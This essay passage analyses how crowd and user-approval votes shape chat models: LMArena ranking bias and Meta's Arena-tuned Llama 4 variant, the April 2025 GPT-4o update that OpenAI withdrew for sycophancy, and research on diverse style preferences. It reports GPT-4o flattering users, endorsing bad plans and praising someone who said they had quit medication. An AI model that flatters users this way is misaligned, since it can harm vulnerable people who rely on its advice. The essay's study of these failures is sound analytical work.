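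LMArena added that the bias disappears as new users vote. The part due to luck does, but slowly. If a score contains 16 lucky points from 2,000 test votes, and those votes still count, about 8 of the points remain after 2,000 new votes and fewer than 2 after 18,000. LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 models at once. By that calculation, LMArena would remove the label while about half of the lucky points remained.

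Singh and colleagues believe that Arena told only some companies they could test many versions privately. LMArena says that any developer may do so as far as its capacity allows, that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere itself since January 2025. It promised to state in a future policy that everyone may test several versions, though such a rule could still mostly benefit companies with as many as 27 to test.

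The weakest part of the reply is the claim that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". In the example with 27 styles, the answers all had the same content, yet the winner still had a lasting advantage of about 27 points. Arena can call that an improvement if it means that voters liked the answers more. But a higher score doesn't show whether the answers also served people better, which was the question in the Llama 4 case.

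### How much of the gap was style?

Luck can't account for most of the gap between the two Mavericks. The identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were 17 points and five places apart. At that spacing, the Mavericks' thirty-place gap would be about 100 points. This estimate is crude because models are closer together in some parts of a ranking than in others, but the 16 points from luck and the 34 points from choosing among 27 styles are each well below it. Tuning the experimental version for chat probably explains most of the gap, as Zuckerberg's account implies.

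It is much less clear what the tuning changed. Meta says that after Maverick's initial training on text and images, it used a light round of training on example answers, then reinforcement learning on progressively harder prompts, and finally a light round of direct preference optimization to fix problems with answer quality. So the downloadable model had also been tuned on preferences, and the tuning Zuckerberg said it lacked was presumably for Arena in particular.

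Meta could have trained the experimental version with different preference data, a different reward model or more conversation. The company wrote that its biggest difficulty in this stage was balancing images, reasoning and conversation, and it could have neglected images and reasoning in a version built only to chat. Any of these changes could have made the answers more complete or better suited to the question, as well as longer and more decorated, and voters would have rewarded both the better content and the style.

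Part of the gap may also come from the implementation problems that Al-Dahle mentioned, which would have lowered the downloadable model's rank if they affected the copy that Arena tested. That model did show some ability on standard tests, scoring 49 and later 50 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's combined Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta didn't release the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't run the same tests to see whether its tuning had reduced its ability.

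Researchers could still take the prompts from the battles that Arena published, give them to the downloadable Maverick, and compare its answers with the experimental version's for length, formatting and mistakes. They could also have new voters compare the experimental version's answers with plain rewrites, to estimate how much the style affected votes on those prompts.

Models with a different style from Meta's could rank near the top of Arena too. In late March 2025, about ten days before Llama 4 came out, an update to GPT-4o also reached second place. Willison quoted OpenAI's short list of changes, which ended with "Fewer emojis".

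## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for sycophancy, April 2025

A month after the update that promised "Fewer emojis", OpenAI changed GPT-4o again. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so freely that the company withdrew it within days. Meta had tuned its Llama 4 variant for Arena's voters, while OpenAI used approval from ChatGPT's own users, including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Both companies treated many people's pooled quick reactions as a measure of success.

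Short-term approval can mislead a developer even if all users have the same tastes. In the example with two camps, some users lost because others outvoted them. But users can also vote for an answer that harms them, because they enjoy its compliment at the time and only later regret its advice.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* called the changes to the model's manner "subtle" and said they made it better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". Complaints about flattery began almost immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

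Willison published the system prompts from before and after the change, which showed that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". He blamed the old wording for a while, but later added that OpenAI had ruled it out as the cause. Other observers said the "vibe" instruction had been there for much longer.

Willison's favourite example of the flattery came from a Reddit user who told the model about a plan to sell "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the title of the user's post, it also recommended investing $30,000.

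VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) describes a more worrying example. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. The model replied "good for you" and praised the user's strength and courage.

That prompt was a test by an account that often criticizes AI companies. But Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that Reddit users were comparing similar replies that the model had given to people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Screenshots like these don't show how often the model behaved this way, or whether the March version would have answered differently. Outsiders had little chance to find out, because the update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the interface that developers use to run tests (the API) (Neowin, *OpenAI releases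 improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025).

### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May described how this might have happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

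The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memories of earlier chats make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

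Small changes can add up like this because tuning amplifies differences in reward. Suppose the starting model gives a frank answer and a flattering one equally often, and the combined reward favours the frank one by 0.25. With β = 0.1, the tuned model is frank 92% of the time. If one change cuts the reward gap by 0.1, the model is still frank 82% of the time, and a tester might not notice. Three such changes together bring the gap to −0.05, and the model flatters 62% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate why testing each change separately isn't enough.

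OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The company could test it by retraining the update without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes in turn, and measuring sycophancy each time. OpenAI has not published such a test, which researchers call an ablation.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, supports OpenAI's account but adds another way in which approval shaped the model. Engineers had built many versions of the update and chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. The version that stood out became known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to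 come back to it daily.

User approval could therefore have favoured flattery twice, first in training HH and then in choosing it over the alternatives. Removing the thumbs reward would have addressed only the training. OpenAI had also chosen a version this way in August 2024, when it released a GPT-4o update because experiments and feedback had shown that users tended to prefer it. The company admitted at the time that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed.

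The thumbs explanation also doesn't easily account for the March version. On 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version, which OpenAI had restored because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Yet OpenAI described the thumbs reward as new in the April update, and Willison was surprised that the company apparently hadn't used the data this way before.

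If the reward was new in April, it can't explain the flattery in March, but it may have strengthened a tendency the model already had from other training. Ordinary preference data could be one source of that tendency, since Sharma and colleagues found that people in such data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

### Why testing didn't stop the launch

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with generally good results. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, but also high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

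The A/B tests also looked good, but they were a poor check for sycophancy because they measured thumbs clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If the thumbs reward had taught the model to flatter people, a test that counted thumbs would have recorded the flattery as an improvement.

The remaining check was by staff who try out each new model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI said some of these expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their testing. The company launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

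Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if those discussions never became a formal objection, but they suggest different things about how much OpenAI knew before the launch.

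The testers were right this time, but one case isn't enough to determine how much weight a company should give their judgment. That also depends on how often they object to updates that turn out well, which OpenAI didn't report in its account.

The public complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what most users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but people who post screenshots, like people who click thumbs, are not a random sample. Most users may have enjoyed the new version or hardly noticed it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side. But users may tire of repeated compliments, which a short test could miss.

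### What OpenAI changed

The change most visible to outsiders came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, the GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

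OpenAI didn't say how common such answers had been before. It also ran the measurements itself, and a model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on tests that use a similar score. Still, the figures count against the claim by Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, that this kind of flattery was "just the inevitable result" of shaping models' personalities with A/B tests. A developer can apparently reduce such flattery a good deal by adding a reward that discourages it, if the developer is willing to keep that reward when users complain.

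OpenAI made several other promises in its two accounts. Its public documents up to August 2026 only partly show whether it kept them.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What OpenAI has made public since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Let personality problems block a launch | No such case in the release notes |
| Try some updates on volunteers first | No such trial in the release notes |
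| Announce small changes with their known limitations | Notes on several changes of tone in 2026, but no limitations listed |
| Seek broader, "democratic" feedback | A Model Spec revision in September 2025 that drew on public input |
| Offer a choice of personalities | New styles in November 2025 and finer settings that December |

The gaps in the public record don't prove that OpenAI broke its word, since companies rarely announce launches they have cancelled. OpenAI did reverse a smaller update in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. OpenAI has also expanded its testing beyond sycophancy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance on the model.

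OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be the most direct remedy for a reward that favours quick approval, but outsiders can't check whether the company has done this without knowing what it measures and how much weight it gives that measure.

### The demand for GPT-4o's return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The removal surprised Willison (2025), who reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many users of ChatGPT's Reddit forum were very unhappy about it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a protest that got 10,000 upvotes, whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

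Altman relented within a day and let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. He also said OpenAI would make GPT-5 warmer and called the sudden removal of models people relied on a mistake, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*.

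These users wanted the GPT-4o that remained after the rollback, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April after a few days. By OpenAI's own measure, the post-rollback model was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. Its appeal may have come partly from the flattery and partly from qualities that OpenAI could have kept without it.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. Lai calls this loss of choice a key catalyst of the protest, but the study can only show that certain kinds of language tended to appear together.

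All of those posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so they are weak evidence about users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on a much larger set of 61,846 posts that ran to March 2026. These users compared GPT-4o's replacements with the original and asked for continued access and better handling of model changes. But this sample also came from the protest's hashtag, which people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use.

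OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users after it withdrew the update in April. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their earlier feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

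The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was with people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Paying users also had to select it over the default, and Wu notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whatever the user had selected. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

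### Settings instead of one default

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, said in a question session on Reddit that some users had liked the withdrawn version's outgoing manner and many emoji, especially for brainstorming and design, while others found them off-putting (VentureBeat, 2025).

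Earlier that year, OpenAI's January update had made GPT-4o "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji by default, and its March update had made the model use fewer emoji and less markdown. Each change presumably pleased some people and annoyed others.

OpenAI has since let users adjust the style. In November 2025 it added Professional, Candid and Quirky to the tones users could choose from, according to iAfrica. On 19 December it added finer controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that answers with less warmth or enthusiasm should stay just as long and complete. With the emoji setting turned down, the model should use few emoji in chatty replies and none in informational ones.

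A setting gives the model information that pooled votes lack. Users who like plain answers can now ask for fewer headers and lists. But people who never open the settings menu still get the default, which OpenAI has to choose for everyone.

The settings also do little about flattery. None of the four finer controls adjusts how readily the model agrees with the user, and turning warmth down probably wouldn't help, since tone made no clear difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Letting people set how much the model agrees with them would not solve the problem either, because some would choose flattery that harms them.

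People prone to delusions are the most obvious minority that the update may have harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They also describe users who spent hours every day talking to a chatbot that kept validating them. Measured by approval or daily use, such people might rank among the model's most satisfied users. Giving more weight to a minority's votes could help people who like plain answers, but it might make the model flatter these users even more.

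Those cases can't show how much harm the April update did, because they cover many months and have no comparison group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no comparable figure for GPT-4o. Outside researchers can't easily supply the missing evidence. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the continually updated GPT-4o from its API in February 2026, and that the newest fixed version there dates from November 2024.

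It is also unclear whether the people who complained about flattery in April differed from those who asked for GPT-4o back in August. OpenAI could investigate by comparing the thumbs ratings users gave in April 2025 with the warmth settings they chose later. If those who turned warmth down had already disliked the April version, then users were divided in a way that the average approval in the A/B test didn't show. If they had liked it at first, their early ratings were a poor guide to what they wanted in the long run.

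## How far users differ in the style they want

The two-camp examples assumed that people who send the same prompt want different styles. Arena's votes provide some evidence on whether this is true, but they don't show who wants which style. Studies that do record raters' age, country or beliefs have mostly covered values and topics instead of style.

### Tastes in Arena's votes

The most direct estimate comes from *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft from December 2025 by Caoui (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto. Caoui treats each battle as a shopper's choice between two products. The dataset contains 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and Caoui analyzes the 53% in English.

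Style control gives each feature one weight for everybody. Caoui uses a method called random coefficients, which lets the weight differ from user to user:

weight for this user and prompt = average weight + adjustment for the prompt + spread × ν

Here ν is drawn at random from a standard bell curve, separately for each user and feature. The fit finds the averages and spreads that make the whole set of votes most probable, but doesn't recover any one person's ν. A spread of zero would mean that all users agree. To adjust for the prompt, Caoui takes a numerical summary of its meaning and compresses it from 3,072 numbers to the three that best track which features people reward.

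The table converts his estimates into win rates between two answers that differ only in the named feature. For length and bold text, the difference is one standard deviation, which is roughly 1,200 tokens for length and 26 passages for bold text. The last column is calculated from the bell curve.

| What one answer has more of | Win rate with a user of average taste | User one standard deviation keener | User one standard deviation less keen | Users who dislike it |
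|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 67% | 86% | 40% | 26% |
| Bold text | 53% | 69% | 36% | 44% |
| A table | 55% | 74% | 34% | 40% |
| Emoji | 52% | 78% | 25% | 47% |
| Positive instead of neutral tone | 51% | 62% | 41% | 45% |
| Ten points on a benchmark index | 58% | 60% | 57% | Under 1% |

Nearly everyone prefers a more capable model, and by about the same margin. The average user is close to indifferent to emoji, but few individual users are. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similarly tiny average effect in the French data. On Caoui's estimates, an average like that results from strong likes and dislikes that almost cancel out, so a developer who tunes on it would add emoji even though nearly half of users would rather not have them.

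Caoui also finds that the weight on the index of coding ability varies much more from prompt to prompt than from person to person. People want coding skill for code, but on many writing and conversation prompts they lean slightly against the models that have the most of it. Pooling does the most damage when preferences vary mainly between people, as they do for formatting and tone. The weight on bold text, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.62 across users, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 across prompts on the same topic.

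### How far to trust the spread

The data contain only about 1.5 battles per identified user. In the 2025 part, Caoui could follow people only within a session, and the average session had 1.2 battles. With so few battles per person, it is hard to separate a person's tastes from the effects of their prompts. If some prompts call for bold text in a way that the three-number summary of each prompt misses, that effect will show up in the fit as a difference between people. The finding that style tastes belong to the person therefore depends heavily on how well three numbers describe a prompt.

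When people vote only once, the spread in their tastes has to be estimated indirectly, from how win rates change with the opponent. Caoui's example is a large, slow model that wins 60% of its battles against a small, fast one and 60% against another large, slow one. If everybody had the same tastes, making the first model a little larger would raise its win rate equally against both opponents. If tastes differ, the people who chose the small, fast model care about speed and are hard to win over, so the change helps more against the similar opponent. This is a standard argument in economics, but it works only if the rest of the statistical model is right.

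The evidence that tastes differ widely looks weakest for length. If they do, very long answers win less reliably than the average weight suggests, because some users hate them. But the same pattern appears if everyone likes length and the thousandth extra word adds less than the hundredth, as the French data suggest. Caoui's regression has no separate term for these diminishing returns. They are less of a problem for emoji and tables, since the regression only records whether an answer has them. The length estimate also deserves some caution because it depends heavily on the method. Letting the weights vary by user and prompt raises the average weight of length from 0.09 to 0.69, which moves the win rate from 52% to 67%.

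The bell curve is an assumption too. It puts most people near the middle, so it can't show whether users form two groups or a smooth range. The estimates also can't identify the users at either end.

### What better style is worth

Caoui uses the same estimates to measure how much users gained as chat models changed between July 2024 and July 2025. He computes consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay, for the 11 models that made up the market at the start and the 22 at the end. He uses the mix of topics that OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT instead of Arena's. He then repeats the calculation with the 2025 models' style held at the 2024 average to separate the effects of style and capability.

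| | Users pick the best model for each prompt | Users stay with one company |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in surplus | 38% | 54% |
| Share due to style, all topics | 39% | 42% |
| Share due to style, coding | 29% | 32% |
| Share due to style, practical guidance | 44% | 47% |

An outside survey estimated that these models were worth $98 a month to an average American user in 2024. Caoui uses that figure to calculate a total gain of $37 to $53 a month, of which style would account for about $15 to $22.

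The dollar amounts are shaky. Surplus in this kind of model has no natural zero, so a rise of 38% depends on where the scale starts. The split between style and capability avoids that problem but has others. When people can choose afresh for each prompt, adding an exact copy of every model would raise surplus by ln 2, or 0.69 units, compared with a total rise of 1.75 units. Caoui counts the effect of having more models to choose from as capability, which makes style's share look smaller than its share of actual improvement. On the other hand, he counts length as style, although he accepts that longer answers are often more complete. He promises a check that counts length as capability instead, but the draft's appendix for it is still empty.

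Even so, the result is a fair objection to treating style as a bias to subtract, since someone who asks how to plan a trip and gets a readable table has received something of value. The objection is much weaker for tone. Caoui's measure of positive tone includes remarks such as "insightful question", and his method counts anything that wins votes as a benefit. The flattery that participants rated highly in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues would therefore count as a gain in his surplus.

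It is also an average over users, and he doesn't report how many of them were worse off. Those who dislike one company's style can still switch to another, as long as the companies' styles differ.

### Raters whose background is known

To find out whether tastes in style vary with country, age or profession, researchers need to know who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them rate answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations. The ratings date from late 2023 and the models are no longer in use, but few studies since have collected as much information about their raters.

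Model rankings varied with the raters' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States, Llama-7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since the order of the top ten changed substantially in samples of 100 people. Rankings also varied with the topic. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

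People also disagreed when they asked nearly the same question. One cluster of prompts asked whether God exists, and half of the 14 people who wrote them were religious. Their disagreement was probably about the content of the answers, not their formatting. Kirk and colleagues deliberately sought out contested subjects, and they told every model to keep its answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't affect the ratings. The dataset therefore provides very little evidence about tastes in length. Their one test of style pooled all raters. More characters, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores, while line breaks and refusals lowered them, but these features explained only 6% of the variation.

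The dataset shows how a particular group can lose when other people choose the model. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 randomly drawn Americans pick the model they rated highest, then checked how everyone else rated it. When all 100 were white, the chosen model served the population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative sample, but non-white participants were worse off. No choice would have given most people their favourite, since even the most popular model came first in only 45% of opening rounds, in which people compared up to four answers.

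*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express different values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning, or a balance of both.

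People within each country differed widely, which is a reason not to treat a country as having one taste. But part of that spread must be noise, because each person saw only 20 prompts, about seven for each of the two main value scales. People who picked at random among the three edited answers would average near "balanced", but their averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The finding about the models is clearer. The English answers of all 21 models tested clustered at the secular and individualist end, in a region that contained only 41% of the human scores.

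This survey is also about values, which can differ between answers written in the same style. A religious and a secular message of condolence, for example, can have the same length, tone and layout. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether Brazilians or older people prefer more headings, but they released a dataset, Community Alignment, that could answer the question. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators, with a median of 67 each, and at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. With so many repeated votes, researchers could measure the length and formatting of the answers and check whether the same people keep choosing the plain one, which Arena's logs barely allow.

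Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) comes closest to showing both who the users are and what style they prefer. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, interrupts ordinary chats on its own platform to ask users which of two answers they prefer. Of these users, 32% are in Asia and 25% in North America, their median age is 31, and 89% have been to college, which the company infers from their résumés. An answer shown on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

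Scale AI gives the style results only for all users pooled, though it surely has enough votes to break them down by user group. In March 2026, its public ranking listed 26 models with about 334,000 votes between them, or about 167,000 battles if each battle counts once for each model. Users aged 55 and over were 7% of the total in the 2025 report. If they vote as often as everyone else, they have supplied around 12,000 battles, enough for a rough estimate of how much they like long answers.

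Style preferences may vary with age. On HUMAINE, a leaderboard that the participant-recruitment company Prolific built from samples of people in the United States and Britain, rankings of models varied more with age than with the other characteristics recorded. But if older people rank a chatty model lower, the reason could be that they ask different questions or have different standards of accuracy, rather than that they dislike chattiness.

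### Alternatives to one pooled reward

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep pooled votes from overriding minority preferences. One is to replace the single leaderboard with a separate one for each prompt. Frick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model on Arena votes to predict every chat model's score on a given prompt. A system that used these predictions to send each prompt to a suitable model reached first place on Arena in January 2025. Per-prompt rankings help people whose needs show in what they type, such as programmers. But if Caoui is right that tastes in formatting differ mainly between people, they do little for someone who dislikes bold text.

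MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the reward instead. It groups voters by how they vote, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the chat model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues reported better results for minority groups without a loss for the majority. That can happen when some answers suit both groups, but not when the groups want opposite things. In the earlier population, where 60% like long answers and 40% like plain ones, the method would settle on an even mix. Each group would get its preferred style 50% of the time, up from 4% for the minority and down from 96% for the majority. The overall share of answers that match the reader's taste would fall from 59% to 50%.

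Votes alone don't determine which group of users is worst off, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry rewards have meaning. Adding ten to every reward in one group would fit its votes just as well, but the other group would then always look worse off, and training would serve only that group. Someone therefore has to choose a common zero for the two groups.

Personalized rewards avoid that choice by giving different users different answers. In low-rank reward modelling, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer learns a small set of basic rewards from everyone's votes and describes each user by a few weights on them. For a new user, the developer has to estimate only those weights. The number of votes this takes depends on how strong users' tastes are. In the two-camp population, one vote between a long answer and a plain one identifies the voter's camp 90% of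 the time. Caoui's estimates imply weaker tastes for bold text. A developer would be right about two-thirds of the time when using one vote to tell a user who is one standard deviation keener on bold text than average from one who is one standard deviation less keen, and about 85% of the time with nine votes. These figures assume that the answers in each pair differ only in their bold text. Real pairs differ in many other ways, so a developer would need many more votes, and most Arena voters cast one or two.

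A company with regular users can collect enough data to learn each user's preferences, or it can ask them directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's personality settings. Group labels need less data from each user, but Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within each country, which suggests that a reward for "French users" would still go against the preferences of many French people.

None of these methods can learn a preference for something that never appears among the candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues found that four answers sampled in the usual way from a single model included at least one expressing traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

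They then tuned two Llama models towards each value separately, using GPT-4o to choose the better answers. Fine-tuning on the usual candidate answers barely changed the models, even when those answers came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the deliberately varied answers beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, so the results show that the models learned to match its judgments, not that people were happier with the answers.

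The same thing could happen with style. If all four candidates have headings and bold text, a user who wants a plain paragraph can't vote for one, and the log will record a preference for whichever formatted answer had the best content. Asking the model for candidates in different styles would be an easy fix, but nobody seems to have tested it for formatting.

### Has any group's preferred style become rarer?

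No published study seems to have shown that a named group lost its preferred style through tuning. A study would need to establish what style the group prefers, tune a model on pooled votes, and find less of that style afterwards. Caoui estimates tastes but can't say who holds them, and he studies finished models. Kirk and colleagues name groups and show that some of them do worse when others choose the model, but the choice is among existing models and the cause may not be style. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with known groups, clear preferences and a gap between people and models. But the gap is in values, and they didn't compare their 21 models with versions from before preference tuning, so the training text could explain the gap.

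Researchers could use the Community Alignment dataset to run the missing study. They would use half of each person's votes to identify the annotators who reliably prefer short or lightly formatted answers, and check whether they are concentrated in any country or age group. Then they would tune an open model on everybody's votes, count how often it writes in that style before and after tuning, and ask the same annotators to compare the two versions. The dataset's candidate answers may vary too little in formatting for this to work, in which case the researchers would first have to collect new answers, including some plain ones.

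## Where expert judgments part from ordinary votes

Critics who worry that experts lose out when developers pool everyone's votes may be thinking of taste or accuracy. Experts might want terser or more technical answers than other voters do, or they might notice mistakes that other voters miss.

A cardiologist who wants two plain sentences and gets five bulleted paragraphs is like the outvoted users in the two-camp example. But if the cardiologist votes against an answer because it gives the wrong dose and is outvoted, everyone who later gets that kind of answer is worse off, including the people who voted for it.

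The share of voters who notice mistakes can greatly change what a tuned model says. As an invented example, suppose voters compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious correct one. Those who notice the mistake pick the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the rest, who like confidence, pick it 60% of the time. If 5% of voters notice, the wrong answer wins 57.5% of comparisons, and a model that initially gave the two answers equally often gives the wrong one 95% of the time after tuning at β = 0.1. If 30% notice, the wrong answer wins 45% of comparisons, and the tuned model gives it 12% of the time.

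### Graduate students with a search engine

The original *Chatbot Arena* paper compared ordinary votes with more careful judgments. It used a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes over each comparison.

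The table shows how often the judges agreed. The chance columns are calculated from GPT-4-Turbo's win rates, assuming that every judgment picked a winner.

| | Llama-2-13B battles | Expected by chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

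The founders concluded that agreement between voters and experts was high. But GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than its opponents that any two people who usually picked it would agree most of the time, even if they never agreed on when an opponent's answer was better. On the Llama battles, one expert agreed with the voters slightly less often than chance would predict. On the GPT-3.5 battles, the other expert agreed with the voters more often than with the first expert. Neither result is firm, because each figure has a margin of error of at least 7 points.

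In the study they used to defend Arena's votes, its founders attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. They attributed the extra disagreement between voters and experts, 5 to 10 points by their estimate, mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These mistakes didn't change which model won. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of its battles against Llama-2-13B, a lead of about 254 points, while the two experts' judgments implied leads of about 329 and 370. If voters overlook errors equally often in every model's answers, their mistakes shrink the leads but don't change the order. The order could change if one model's errors are easier to miss than another's, and a check on two lopsided pairs can't test that.

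The students were experts only in a loose sense, because Arena's users ask about everything from medicine to poetry, and graduate students have no special training in most of these subjects. Their main advantages over the voters were that they had a search engine and several minutes to judge, and were told to check the answers.

### Arena's expert ranking

In November 2025, Arena added a category called Arena Expert. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* describes it as containing only the hardest prompts from expert users, and Arena tells visitors it covers prompts "created by expert contributors". Arena doesn't explain in either description how it identifies experts. If it judges expertise by the prompt, a student who pastes in an exam question could count as an expert.

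Arena compared the expert and general scores of 139 models as of 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465, so Opus would win about 49% of their battles. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, so Opus would win about 65%. Several versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, and Google's small open Gemma models scored 33 to 70 points lower. Some of the largest changes will be partly luck, because the expert scores use only a subset of the votes.

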